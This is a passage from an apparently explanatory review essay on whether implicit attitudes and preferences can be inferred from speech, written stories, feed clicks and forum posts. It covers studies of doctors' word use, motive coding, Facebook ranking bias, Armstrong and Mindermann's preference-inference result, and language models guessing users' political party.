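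Testing many word categories creates the opposite problem, which is finding patterns where there are none. If researchers test 75 categories unrelated to bias and accept any result below the 5% threshold, they will get about four false positives on average. Chance alone could therefore produce a list as long as either of those in the table. Correcting for the number of tests prevents most of these errors but makes real patterns harder to detect. A study needs about 85 doctors to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .30 in a single planned test, and about 190 if it tests 75 categories with the strictest common correction.

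Wolsiefer and colleagues suggest that the difference could also be real. Residents in the Southwest may talk differently from established physicians in the Midwest, and bias against Hispanic patients may show up in different words than bias against Black patients does. They add that people are less accurate at recognizing Hispanic faces than Black faces, so a doctor might not always have the patient's ethnicity in mind. Recording the same doctors with both groups of patients would test these explanations. Until someone does, chance is the simpler explanation, because we would expect poor agreement with these sample sizes anyway. Even if each group and setting does have its own markers, that would help a developer little, because the program would need a separate list for each attitude and each kind of conversation.

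### A second look at the Arizona recordings

The 2025 paper reanalyzes the Arizona recordings, so it is not an independent check on the word list. It examines whether doctors' bias and word choice predict patients' satisfaction. After each visit, patients rated statements such as "This doctor likes me", and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score from 1 to 7.

They found no straight-line relation between doctors' bias and patients' satisfaction. In an exploratory analysis, they found a curved relation, with lower satisfaction only among patients of the most biased doctors. Patients in all three groups were very satisfied, with predicted scores of 6.46 for doctors with low bias, 6.49 for average bias and 6.25 for high bias.

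Doctors' use of work-related words was associated with higher bias in the 2023 analysis and with higher patient satisfaction in this one. The satisfaction result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Of the 75 further categories they explored, only articles such as "a" and "the" were still related to satisfaction after correction. Patients were happier with doctors who used more articles, but the researchers can only guess why.

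Two results depended on the doctor's bias. Among highly biased doctors, satisfaction was lower when the doctor said "I" and "me" more often, and when doctor and patient used function words, such as pronouns and prepositions, more similarly. The second result is surprising because people who match each other's style this way usually get along better. Wolsiefer and colleagues suggest that patients may distrust the matching when it comes from a biased doctor, or resent having to adapt to one. Both results came from a set of nine planned comparisons, and neither would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

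If the results did hold up, it would be hard for a program to infer bias from words, because the same habit of speech would mean different things from biased and unbiased doctors. Interpreting the words would require already knowing the doctor's bias.

Doctors may also convey bias in ways that a transcript leaves out. In earlier research, doctors with stronger implicit racial bias talked more and faster, and their Black patients trusted them less. A sarcastic tone can also make a friendly sentence unfriendly. A program that analyzes audio might therefore detect bias better than one that reads only text, though the word-count studies did not test this.

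### Do the words depend on the patient?

Hagiwara and colleagues studied only visits with Black patients, and the Arizona team studied only visits with Hispanic patients, so neither team compared how a doctor spoke to different groups. A doctor who often says "we" to Black patients may say it just as often to White ones. The recordings therefore can't show whether the patient's ethnicity influenced the doctor's words, and Gawronski and colleagues' definition of implicit bias requires that influence.

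Studies of medical records do compare patients by race. *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* analyzed 1.8 million critical care records, controlling for the patient's gender and diagnosis. Negative emotion words made up 1.39% of the text about Black patients and 1.42% of the text about White patients, a difference of three words in 10,000. *Examining Linguistic Differences in Electronic Health Records for Diverse Patients With Diabetes* found the opposite pattern, with more words conveying negativity, fear and disgust in physicians' notes on Black patients.

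The two kinds of records serve different purposes, and the researchers used different word lists, so both results could be correct. Neither result identifies a biased doctor, because comparing groups of patients shows only how language varies across a hospital or health system.

A better study would combine the two designs by measuring each doctor's bias, recording the doctor with patients from several groups, and testing whether the change in wording between groups correlates with the bias score. The equivalent for the news reader would be to compare her comments on side A with her comments on side B, ideally about articles of similar quality, since counting her pronouns over three months would reveal very little about her attitudes.

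### Motives in stories about pictures

Psychologists have been inferring implicit motives from text for much longer. An implicit motive is an unconscious disposition to find certain kinds of experience rewarding. Unlike an attitude, it is not an evaluation of a particular person or group. Researchers most often study the needs for power, achievement and affiliation, which means close and friendly relationships.

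The usual test is the Picture Story Exercise, which *Are implicit motives revealed in mere words?* (Schultheiss, 2013) describes in detail. Participants look at four to eight pictures of people in social situations and spend about five minutes writing an imaginative story about each. Trained coders then mark every passage that expresses one of the motives.

Researchers derived the coding rules from experiments in which they aroused a motive in one group of participants, left another group alone, and had both write stories about the same pictures. Themes that were more common in the aroused group became signs of the motive. In David Winter's system, which most researchers now use, a coder marks power when a character controls, persuades or impresses others, or gives help that nobody asked for. Achievement includes excellent performance, competition and distress at failure. Affiliation includes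 enjoying a relationship or longing to restore one.

In one example, a ship's captain is famous for saving a crew. A coder would mark power for both the rescue and the fame. A passenger who misses his wife and children would count toward affiliation. The word "miss" is a poor guide on its own, because it can also mean failing to hit a target or catch a train.

Coding stories by hand is slow. Coders must first reach about 85% agreement with an expert on practice stories, and then each spends 20 to 30 minutes on each participant's stories. With two coders and 100 participants, the work takes more than 80 hours. Schultheiss tested whether the program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count could replace human coders, using stories by 113 American and 100 German students.

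He kept only the word categories that predicted the coders' scores in both countries:

| Motive | More of | Less of |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Anger words | Tentative words |
| Achievement | Achievement and optimism words | Tentative words, negations, family words |
| Affiliation | Positive feelings, social words, friend words | Tentative words |

Weighted combinations of these categories correlated with the coders' scores at between .35 and .52. For the German stories, two human coders' scores correlated at between .74 and .86, so the word counts matched a coder's scores much less closely than a second coder's did. The word-count correlations are also somewhat inflated, because Schultheiss tested the weights on the same students he had used to derive them.

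Still, the same categories worked in two languages, whereas the doctor studies showed no such consistency. The categories also make sense, since a story about friends will naturally contain the word "friend". It probably helps that everyone writes about the same pictures and that researchers can tell from the coding rules roughly which words to expect.

The comparison with the doctors is not entirely fair, though. Schultheiss's program and his coders scored the same stories, so a high correlation shows that the two scoring methods agree. The doctor studies compared speech with scores on a reaction-time test that the doctors had taken weeks before the recordings. Developers also have to predict something outside the text, which is harder.

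### What agreement with coders can establish

A large language model should be able to agree with human coders more closely than a word count can, because Winter's rules mostly concern the meaning of a sentence, and a model can distinguish missing a wife from missing a train. It would also save most of the 80 hours. But even very close agreement would show only that the model applies the rules as people do. Two graphologists who learned from the same manual might agree on every signature, and that would be no reason to believe that handwriting reveals character.

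Evidence that the motives exist has to come from elsewhere. Some of it comes from the arousal experiments, which show that the stories change in response to something the researchers changed. In a second study, Schultheiss found that word-count scores also rose and fell with experimental arousal. In the German sample, scores for power and achievement helped predict students' emotional well-being when he took into account how well they were doing with their goals in those areas.

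The effect of arousal shows that stories reflect a temporary state, but to measure a lasting motive, their scores must also be stable. Across the six pictures that both groups of students saw, the internal consistency of the coders' scores ranged from .36 to .61, compared with .80 for the Implicit Association Test. A model trained to imitate the coders would reproduce this inconsistency.

The word counts may also have picked up things that the coders did not. Women scored higher than men on affiliation in both countries, as in earlier research. Among the German students, gender correlated at .32 with the coders' affiliation scores but at .47 with the word-count scores. Part of the word-count score may therefore reflect a difference in vocabulary between men and women that has little to do with the motive. The word counts for the three motives also overlapped, while the coders' scores were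 largely independent.

Neither the coders' scores nor the word counts were closely related to the motives the students reported on a questionnaire. Researchers in this field take that as a good sign, because they regard implicit and self-reported motives as different things. But the relation would also be weak if the stories measured nothing stable, so the predictions about well-being matter more than the agreement between scorers.

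### From set tasks to chat logs

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have used a language model to predict individuals' Implicit Association Test scores from their free text or chat logs. The studies of doctors' speech and written stories give some idea of how hard that would be.

The subject of a text strongly affects its words. In Schultheiss's samples, the picture accounted for about half of the variation in achievement and affiliation themes. Researchers can adjust for this when everyone writes about the same six pictures. But chatbot users choose their own subjects, and someone who wants help with a job application will use many work and achievement words whatever their motives. The story writers also hardly ever used "I", which is common in ordinary writing about oneself, so a scoring rule developed on their stories may not work on such writing.

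A language model has one statistical advantage over a dictionary of categories. It can read everything a person has written and return a single estimate, so the researcher has one correlation to test instead of 75. The test would have to use people whose data was not used to build the system. Ideally, each person would take the Implicit Association Test several times, for the reliability reasons already described.

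The researcher would also need to ask participants directly about the attitude. A user who writes that she can't stand side B's columnists has stated her view, and a model given that sentence will probably predict her test score better than chance. The model's predictions would be evidence of something implicit only if they were more accurate than predictions made from participants' own answers.

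## Facebook's feed: learning prejudice from fast clicks

People scrolling through a feed write very little, but they leave a long record of clicks and pauses. Much of this behavior is automatic, meaning fast and with little deliberation. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked whether a program that learns from such behavior picks up prejudices that users would not want. They ran experiments in which people chose movies, and examined how Facebook ranked posts and suggested friends in the United States and India.

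### When choices don't match preferences

A platform that ranks content by predicted clicks relies on revealed preference, the assumption that people want what they choose. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl. The guest may want more, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl away.

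Their model divides a user into an impulsive self, which moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a forward-looking self, which weighs whether the visit is worth the time. Suppose a user benefits from ten items per visit on average. Each item is worth 1.5 to her and takes time worth 1 to her elsewhere, so the visit leaves her 5 better off. After she has had enough, impulse carries her from each item to another with probability *p*. She then sees *p*/(1 − *p*) extra items on average, each of which takes time worth 1 and gives her nothing.

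| Strength of impulse (*p*) | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | −4 |

If the platform made its content more tempting, her visits would grow from 10 items to 14, while her benefit would fall from 5 to 1. With *p* at 0.9, her forward-looking self would expect a loss and stop visiting, which is how the model explains heavy users who suddenly quit. If she had no impulsive self, longer visits would mean she was happier, and the platform could rely on revealed preference, but it can't tell from the length of her visits which case applies.

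### A formula for biased clicks

Agan and colleagues apply the same idea to prejudice. They compare content from a user's own group, such as people of the same race, with content from an out-group. If *u* is how much the user values a post, the chance that she clicks on it is

1/(1 + e^(−*u*(1 − *b*)))

where *b* is her bias. For own-group posts, *b* is zero. If *u* is 1, she clicks on an own-group post 73% of the time. With a bias of 0.2, she clicks on an out-group post that she values equally 69% of the time.

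In the model, the bias *b* is larger when people choose fast, an assumption based on earlier psychology experiments, but slow choices can be biased too. A program that ranks posts by clicks would therefore place out-group posts lower than the user's own valuation would, and lower still if it learned from fast clicks.

The formula works backwards when *u* is negative, meaning the user clicks less than half the time. If *u* is −1 and *b* is 0.2, she clicks on 27% of own-group posts and 31% of out-group posts, so the bias helps the out-group. This matters because people in the movie experiments chose fewer than a fifth of the movies they saw. Subtracting a fixed penalty from *u* for out-group content would fix this without changing the rest of the argument.

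### Choosing movies in a hurry

The first experiment had 981 participants, recruited to match the racial makeup of the United States. They looked through up to 42 movies, three at a time, and chose four. Each movie came with a real review and a recommender's name. The names suggested a race and gender, and the researchers assigned them to movies at random, so the quality of the movies could not explain a preference for some names over others. A recommender counted as own-group if they shared the participant's race or gender.

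The researchers told some participants that they had only five minutes and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They told the others that they had plenty of time, fifteen minutes. Hurried participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a movie recommended by someone in their own group than one recommended by someone outside it. For unhurried participants, the gap was 1.4 points in the paper's text and 0.9 in its regression table, where it is not statistically significant. In the table, hurrying widened the gap by 2.1 points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 4.

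The second experiment, with 753 white men, did not reproduce this effect. The own-group preference was 0.5 points among hurried participants and 0.8 among the others, and neither was statistically significant. The estimates are imprecise enough that hurrying could still have an effect of about 2 points, as in the first experiment.

The time pressure may have been too weak to make people choose automatically. In the first experiment, hurried participants took 3.8 minutes on average and the others took 5.7, or about 9 and 13 seconds for each movie they saw. Agan (2025), a trial registration with the same main title, describes a larger experiment with about 3,200 white men, in which hurried participants would have either five minutes or one. The researchers write in the registration that they do not know how fast people need to go. The registration listed no results as of March 2026.

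### What the programs learned from the choices

The researchers used the choices from each experiment to train two programs that ranked movies by how likely a person was to choose them. One learned from the choices of 70% of the hurried participants and the other from those of 70% of the unhurried ones. Both then ranked movies for the remaining participants.

| Training data | Own-group advantage in people's choices | Own-group advantage in the program's ranking |
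|---|---|---|
| First experiment, hurried | 3.1 points | 2.7 slots |
| First experiment, unhurried | 1.4 points | 1.0 slot |
| White men, hurried | 0.5 points | 3.3 slots |
| White men, unhurried | 0.8 points | 1.9 slots |

In both experiments, the program that learned from hurried choices favored the user's own group more. Agan and colleagues also conclude that a program can show a clear bias even when researchers can't detect one in the choices it learned from. This is partly because rankings exaggerate small differences. If the program predicts that someone is almost equally likely to choose either of two movies, it still has to rank one above the other. Predictions also average out much of the randomness in individual choices, which makes any difference between groups easier to see.

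The rankings for white men are weaker evidence than they look. Hurried men favored their own group slightly less than unhurried men did, yet the program trained on the hurried men's choices favored that group more. The researchers trained only one program on each set of choices. Even a program trained on random choices would pick up some accidental difference between groups and apply it consistently, so a statistical test of its rankings could find a "significant" bias. Retraining the programs many times on different samples of participants would show how much of the 3.3 slots is accidental.

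A third experiment tested how a biased ranking affects the people who use it. All 757 participants were white men in a hurry. Some saw the movies in random order, and others saw them as ranked by the program trained on the hurried white men. The program placed own-group movies about eight slots higher than the rest. The own-group preference was under 1 point with the random order and about 4 points with the program's order, presumably because people tend to choose from what they see first. If a platform then trained its program on these choices, the program would be learning partly from its own earlier ranking.

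### Comparing two parts of Facebook

To see whether the same thing happens on a real platform, the researchers interviewed 662 Facebook users in the United States in 2020. The users shared their screens over Zoom and went through the first 60 posts in News Feed, which ranks posts from friends and others. They rated each post from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"), while the interviewer noted the apparent race of each post's author.

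With 436 of these users, the interviewers also went through 60 suggestions from People You May Know, which recommends new friends. The users rated how familiar they were with each person. The researchers repeated the study with about 200 users in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims instead of racial groups.

The table gives the own-group advantage after adjusting for the ratings. The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

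| System | Own-group advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| News Feed, United States | 1.19 slots | 0.78 to 1.60 |
| People You May Know, United States | −0.24 slots | −0.66 to 0.19 |
| News Feed, India | 1.11 slots | 0.33 to 1.89 |
| People You May Know, India | 0.15 slots | −0.53 to 0.83 |

In the American feeds, a post from someone of the user's own race ranked 1.19 slots higher out of 60, while a post that the user rated one standard deviation higher ranked only 1.69 slots higher. Coming from someone of the same race therefore had about the same effect as a rating 0.7 standard deviations higher. It also raised a post's chance of being in the top ten by 2.2 percentage points, from a base of about 17%. In India, the effect on the top ten was too small to detect.

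Agan and colleagues argue that people react to posts more automatically than they choose friends, so News Feed learns from more biased behavior. In a separate survey of 300 people, respondents said they deliberated more about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. The difference appeared on all nine measures but was modest, at 0.22 standard deviations for the combined measures.

### Is deliberation what makes the difference?

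News Feed and People You May Know differ in many other ways. For example, News Feed ranks posts, mostly by people the user already knows, while People You May Know ranks people they might want to know. The researchers could not see how either system worked, so they can't rule out that Facebook designed them to use different information.

The researchers also adjusted for different things: for News Feed, they compared posts that users equally wanted to see, while for People You May Know, they compared people who were equally familiar. But a user may know a former classmate well and not want to add him as a friend, so the second comparison doesn't show whether the suggestions match the friends users want.

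The finding of no bias in the friend suggestions also depends on the sample. The American participants were mostly women, their average age was about 27, and about 40% were Asian. When the researchers reweighted the data to match the US population, the own-group advantage in People You May Know became 0.35 slots, with an interval from about −0.5 to 1.2. The reweighted figure for News Feed was 1.19, so in this analysis the two systems could be equally biased.

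Closeness could explain part of the News Feed result. Facebook may favor posts by people with whom a user often interacts, and these people may be more likely to share the user's race. The researchers checked this for family members and found an own-group advantage of 1.16 slots among posts by people outside the user's family. They did not report a similar check for close friends.

The audit also has little evidence that users' clicks were biased. For each of about 100 users, the researchers looked at the last ten posts the user had liked or commented on, and 59.9% of these were by people from the user's own group. Only 44.7% of the posts that users rated highest were by people from their own group, so the researchers see a bias in behavior. But own-group posts also made up 60.1% of the posts by people that the researchers recorded in the feeds. The 44.7% appears to be a share of all posts,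 including those by companies. If the 59.9% is a share of posts by people only, users interacted with own-group posts roughly in proportion to how often they saw them.

### Whether the ratings show what users want

The case for unwanted bias depends on users' ratings. Users rated own-group and out-group posts about equally on average, but they might have been hiding a preference from the interviewer. If so, News Feed's ranking would have reflected that hidden preference and matched what users wanted better than their ratings did. Random errors in the ratings couldn't explain the result this way, because they would affect both groups of posts alike.

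Agan and colleagues give three reasons to trust the ratings:

- **Users did not know that the study was about race.** The researchers asked 50 of them what they thought its purpose was, and nobody mentioned race. This is fairly good evidence, although people can be careful about race without suspecting that anyone is studying it.
- **Hiding a bias would require keeping a running tally across 60 posts.** This is less convincing. A user could simply be a little more generous whenever a post came from someone of another race.
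- **Dishonest ratings should have affected People You May Know too.** But there the interviewers asked about familiarity, and people have much less reason to hide whether they recognize someone.

Even honest ratings would not settle what users really want. Agan and colleagues call deliberate choices "preferences" for convenience and say that nobody can definitively know a person's true preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise choose to treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the actual ones. Under Fazio's theory of attitudes, the fast clicks would carry more weight.

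Slow choices aren't always better than fast ones. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *The Inversion Problem* that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when people are well practiced in a predictable setting. A user might also rate a friend's dull post highly because she feels she ought to be interested. If she scrolls past it the next day, that may be better evidence than the rating of how much it interests her.

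The ratings also don't show what users endorse. Someone who rates posts by Black and white friends equally might not reject a preference for one group. To find out whether she would, the researchers would have had to show her the pattern in her own clicks and ask what she thought of it.

### Learning from other people's clicks

A user's biased ranking may reveal very little about that user, because programs usually learn from many people at once. Suppose 100 users value own-group and out-group posts equally, and all of them click on 73.1% of own-group posts. Ninety click on out-group posts at the same rate, but the other ten have a bias of 0.2 and click on only 69% of them. If the program pools everyone's clicks, it predicts click rates of 73.1% for own-group posts and 72.7% for out-group posts. Sorting by these predictions puts own-group posts first for all 100 users, including the 90 with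 no bias.

The movie programs worked in a similar way. They used each person's age, gender, race, education, favorite genre and viewing frequency, but had no record of that person's choices. The researchers tested them on people whose choices were not used in training. Two white men with the same profile would get the same ranking of the same movies, even if one always preferred recommendations from Black women. The ranking is based on how similar people chose, so it gives no further evidence about either man.

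Commercial platforms also use a person's own history, so their rankings may contain some evidence about her. The Facebook audit can't show how much, because it reports averages across users. The developer of the news application could check by predicting the reader's clicks twice, once with her own log and once without it. If the program still predicts without her log that she will close side B's articles, that part of the prediction comes from other readers, and the developer should not store it as her attitude.

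Pooling can also hide prejudice. In the example with 100 users, the program would underestimate the bias of the ten biased users, because most of its data came from unbiased users.

### Why behavior alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

Training a separate program for each user would avoid pooling, but it would not show whether a user's clicks reflect what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a perfect record of someone's behavior could not settle this without further assumptions.

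They describe a person using three mathematical objects:

- **A policy** specifies what she would do in every possible situation.
- **A reward function** specifies how much she wants each outcome.
- **A planner** turns the reward function into a policy, and includes all her biases and errors.

An observer who knows the policy has to work out the other two. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line, because a planner can simply ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy. The observer therefore can't rule out any reward function, however long she watches. For the news reader, these two explanations fit equally well:

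- She wants side A's articles and always chooses what she wants.
- She wants side B's articles and always chooses the opposite of what she wants.

Both explanations predict that she will close side B's articles, now and in any future test. Almost everyone would reject the second, but the log contains no evidence against it.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that this kind of problem can't be solved by choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Three absurd explanations are always among the simplest: that she wants nothing and happens to behave this way, that she wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake, and that she wants the reverse and always fails. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which both her wants and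 her way of pursuing them are reversed.

These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every human bias.

The same problem appears in the formula for biased clicks. If a user clicks on 69% of out-group posts, she may value them at 1 and have a bias of 0.2, or value them at 0.8 and have no bias. Her clicks understate how much she likes these posts in the first case but are accurate in the second, where she likes them less than the own-group posts that she values at 1. More clicks would give a better estimate of the 69% but would not show which case is true.

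Armstrong and Mindermann's own example is a poker game. Alice has a strong hand and stays in, even though her opponent Bob is playing as if his is stronger. She may be judging the odds from the cards and trying to win his money, or judging them from his confidence and trying to flatter him by letting him win. We could learn more by watching her play when she knows Bob's hand, but only if we assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

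People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often reach the same judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational behavior. They call these beliefs "normative assumptions" and say a program needs some of them too.

### Which assumptions would help

Software that infers people's goals most often assumes that they mostly choose what they want, with random errors. Over many choices, these errors cancel out. But a bias pushes choices in the same direction every time, so a program that assumes random errors will mistake it for a preference. If the news reader closes side B's articles out of habit, the program will become more confident that she dislikes side B each time she closes one.

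Another option is to treat people's considered answers as unbiased. Agan and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask a small sample of users how much they want to see various posts, learn which kinds of posts get fewer clicks than the answers predict, and raise those posts in everyone's ranking. The platform wouldn't need to label anyone's race, because its ranking program would learn the gap between clicks and answers from whatever features of the posts it has. But if users adjust their answers to look better, the correction would push the ranking toward what they think they should want.

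A platform could also compare different kinds of behavior. In Agan and colleagues' survey of 576 adults, people said they think more carefully about some online actions than others. *The Inversion Problem* proposes using these differences to infer a person's mental state. Clicking on an article is probably more automatic than reading it to the end or commenting on it. If people often click on a certain kind of content but rarely finish it, their clicks are probably a poor guide to what they want.

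This method requires an assumption about how quickly bias shrinks as people slow down, and that assumption can reverse the conclusion about which group people prefer on reflection. In the first movie experiment, the own-group preference was 3.1 points among hurried participants and 1.4 among unhurried ones. Suppose each figure is the sum of a considered preference, which is the same in both conditions, and a bias that grows with haste. If hurrying doubles the bias, the bias is 1.7 points for unhurried people, and their considered preference is 0.3 points in favor of the other group. If hurrying multiplies the bias by five, the bias is about 0.4 points for unhurried people, and their considered preference is about 1 point in favor of their own group.

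Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that addressing this difficulty would require a mathematical model of automatic behavior, and that psychologists mostly know the direction of such effects but not their size. To their knowledge, nobody had yet developed formal techniques for combining such models with machine learning. They still expect imperfect methods to help, and point out that search engines improved once their designers allowed for people's tendency to click on the top result.

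The application could compare the articles the news reader closes while scrolling with those she saves to read later. If she saves as many from side B as from side A, the fact that she closes side B's articles quickly is weaker evidence that she dislikes that side.

*Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that programs help people work out what they would choose after careful thought with all the available information. The application could show the reader how often she closes side B's articles and ask whether she wants her feed to reflect that. Her answer would be better evidence of what she endorses than anything in the log, though she might still not know why she closes the articles. Whether an assistant should follow the log if she rejects the pattern is a separate question.

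## Forum posts: inferring political views the writer did not state

Party preference is easier to check than what someone wants from a feed, because most people who favor a party know it and will say so if asked. Researchers can then compare a program's guess with the person's own answer. When the program is not given that answer, it is inferring an undisclosed attitude.

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked two language models to infer from people's posts on two websites which American party each writer was closer to. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. Both date from 2024 and are several generations older than the models now in use.

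### How the researchers knew each writer's party

On Debate.org, two people argue for and against a proposition. The researchers used 22,265 arguments posted by 3,511 users who had named a party in their profiles (1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats). The person who started each debate filed it under one of 23 categories, and the researchers treated all debates outside "Politics" as general text.

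Reddit users don't list a party, so the researchers found people who had commented in two partisan communities, r/Conservative and r/democrats, and kept those whose comments there had positive scores on average, meaning more upvotes than downvotes. They drew 1,000 people at random from each community and ended up with 993 "Republicans" and 999 "Democrats". They gathered up to 100 recent comments per person from across Reddit, left out those from the two source communities, and joined each person's comments from the same community into one text. GPT-4o sorted the communities into the same 23 categories.

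The Reddit label is itself an inference. To check it, five of the researchers read 50 upvoted comments from the two communities and guessed each writer's party. Their guesses matched the label 85% of the time on average, and their majority vote matched it 92% of the time. The comments evidently sounded partisan in the expected direction, but nobody asked the commenters which party they supported, so a libertarian who comments on r/Conservative and votes for neither party would count as a Republican.

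### From single texts to a guess about a person

For each text, the models had to answer "Republican" or "Democratic" and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the answers by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two parties. Each party's F1 combines the share of the model's labels for that party that were correct with the share of the party's members that the model found. If the parties are equal in size and the model makes as many mistakes about one as about the other, macro F1 equals accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0.8 means that the model was right about 80% of the time.

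When inferring political views from a single text, GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, while Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. One text is poor evidence, but GPT-4o's confidence ratings helped identify its more reliable inferences. It did no better than guessing on the texts where its confidence was lowest and scored above 0.8 on those where it was highest.

The researchers tried three ways of combining the guesses about each user. Suppose GPT-4o labels three of someone's texts Republican, with confidence 1, 1 and 2, and two Democratic, with confidence 4 and 5. A majority vote labels the user Republican, three to two. A confidence-weighted average scores the user 4/13, or 0.31, on a scale from 0 (Democratic) to 1 (Republican), which rounds to Democratic. The maximum-confidence method takes a majority vote among only the texts with the highest confidence, here the single text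 rated 5, so it also labels the user Democratic. This method did best in 10 of 12 comparisons.

| GPT-4o's macro F1 | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One general text | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| One user, general texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| One user, general texts after stricter filtering | 0.670 | 0.722 |
| One user, political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

The user scores in the table come from the maximum-confidence method, which used an average of only 2.4 out of 21 general texts per user on Reddit and 1.6 out of 5.4 on Debate.org. Someone who rarely mentions politics may still reveal their party in one or two posts, and a program has more chances to find such posts when the person writes more. This probably helps explain why GPT-4o did better with Reddit users than with Debate.org users, although single Reddit texts were slightly harder. When the researchers split the Reddit data into five parts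 and scored each separately, the user score fell from 0.799 to 0.689, presumably because each part held only a few of a user's texts.

They made that split to compare the language models with older kinds of classifier, which learn from posts by people whose party is known. On single general texts, GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the best of these, with 0.619 to 0.612 on Debate.org, where the difference was not significant, and 0.606 to 0.579 on Reddit. It also led slightly in guessing a Reddit user's party when both used a majority vote, with 0.642 to 0.619. Confidence weighting raised GPT-4o's score to 0.693. The researchers did not try this with the older classifiers because, they said, those produce no confidence scores, although several of the types they used can report a probability. GPT-4o's bigger advantage may be that it needed only a few sentences of instructions, while an older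 classifier needs thousands of labeled posts.

### What gave the writers away

Political texts were the most revealing, but religion came close on Debate.org, with a user score of 0.742. Science (0.698) and health (0.687) were also revealing, while sports, music, fashion and movies were less so. Largely the same topics were easy for both models, and GPT-4o's results by topic were similar on the two websites, with a correlation of .67. Topics tended to be more revealing if their language resembled political language or if the same people also took part in political discussions.

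To see which words mattered, Lee and colleagues took each word in a category of texts and averaged GPT-4o's confidence over the texts that contained it. Confidence was low for texts with "penny", "foods", "space" or "car" and high for texts with "tax", "abortion" or "climate". It was also high for texts with certain words that have no obvious political meaning, such as "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". These averages can't show that the model relied on a particular word, because a text that mentions Tesla may be political in other ways.

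Democrats on Reddit used "Taylor Swift" and "Rivian", an electric vehicle maker, more than Republicans did. Both parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally, so those words alone could not have distinguished the parties. The model presumably responded to what people wrote about these subjects. But someone who argues in a health debate that abortion should be illegal has stated a political view and left out only the name of her party.

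The Reddit categories also contained a good deal of political content. "Funny" included a community for Jordan Peterson memes, "Society" included MarchAgainstNazis, and "Science" included both climatechange and climateskeptics.

The researchers therefore repeated the test with a stricter filter. They trained a classifier on half of the users to recognize political text, then removed whatever it flagged from the other half's general texts. GPT-4o's score fell only slightly on Debate.org, from 0.685 to 0.670. On Reddit it fell from 0.799 to 0.722, losing about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. The filter was not very good at recognizing political text on Reddit, with a macro F1 of 0.673, so some political text must have remained, and the score for posts with none could be lower still.

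### Why these users were easier than most

Everyone in the study had either named a party in a profile or commented in a party's online community. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such people are more willing than average to signal their politics, and someone who wants to hide a political view may write differently. The exact cutoff for upvotes seems to have made little difference, since GPT-4o did about equally well with more and less popular users in the partisan communities, but all of those users had chosen to comment there. The researchers also collected the partisan discussions in September 2024, shortly before a presidential election, when politics may have come up more often elsewhere on Reddit too.

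The task was also easier because it offered a choice between only two parties. The samples contained no independents, and the models could not answer "neither" or "can't tell". Suppose a third of a forum's users favor neither party. A model that has to pick one will be wrong about all of them, so even if it classifies 80% of the others correctly, its overall accuracy will be only 53%.

These users also knew their own politics, so the results don't show whether a model could detect a prejudice that the writer doesn't recognize.

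### When few people hold the attitude

Each party made up half of each sample, but many attitudes a developer might want to detect are much less common. In the earlier example, where 10% of readers were averse to side B, a program with 90% accuracy was wrong about half of the readers it flagged.

With 80% accuracy, the result is worse. Among 1,000 users, the program flags 80 of the 100 who hold the attitude and 180 of the 900 who don't, so only 80 of the 260 flagged users (about 31%) hold it.

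In general, if *a* is the accuracy for both groups and *h* is the share of users who hold the attitude, the share of flagged users who really hold it is

*ah* / [*ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)]

| Share of users who hold the attitude | Share of flagged users who hold it, at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 25% | 57% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 1% | 4% |

If 10% of users hold the attitude, the program would need to classify about 97% of those who hold it and about 97% of those who don't correctly for 80% of its flags to be right.

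A developer could instead flag only the clearest cases. Suppose a stricter cutoff catches half of the 100 people who hold the view and wrongly flags 2% of the other 900 users. It flags 68 people, 50 of them correctly, so 74% of the labels are right, but it misses the other 50 people who hold the view.

*Language Models Model Us* tested whether GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, could infer facts about people from essays in their 2012 OkCupid dating profiles. It identified the writers' gender correctly 86% of the time, compared with about 50% for always guessing the more common gender. It identified their sexual orientation correctly 67% of the time. Answering "straight" for everyone would have been right 93% of the time but would have identified no gay or bisexual writers.

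### From one stated attitude to another

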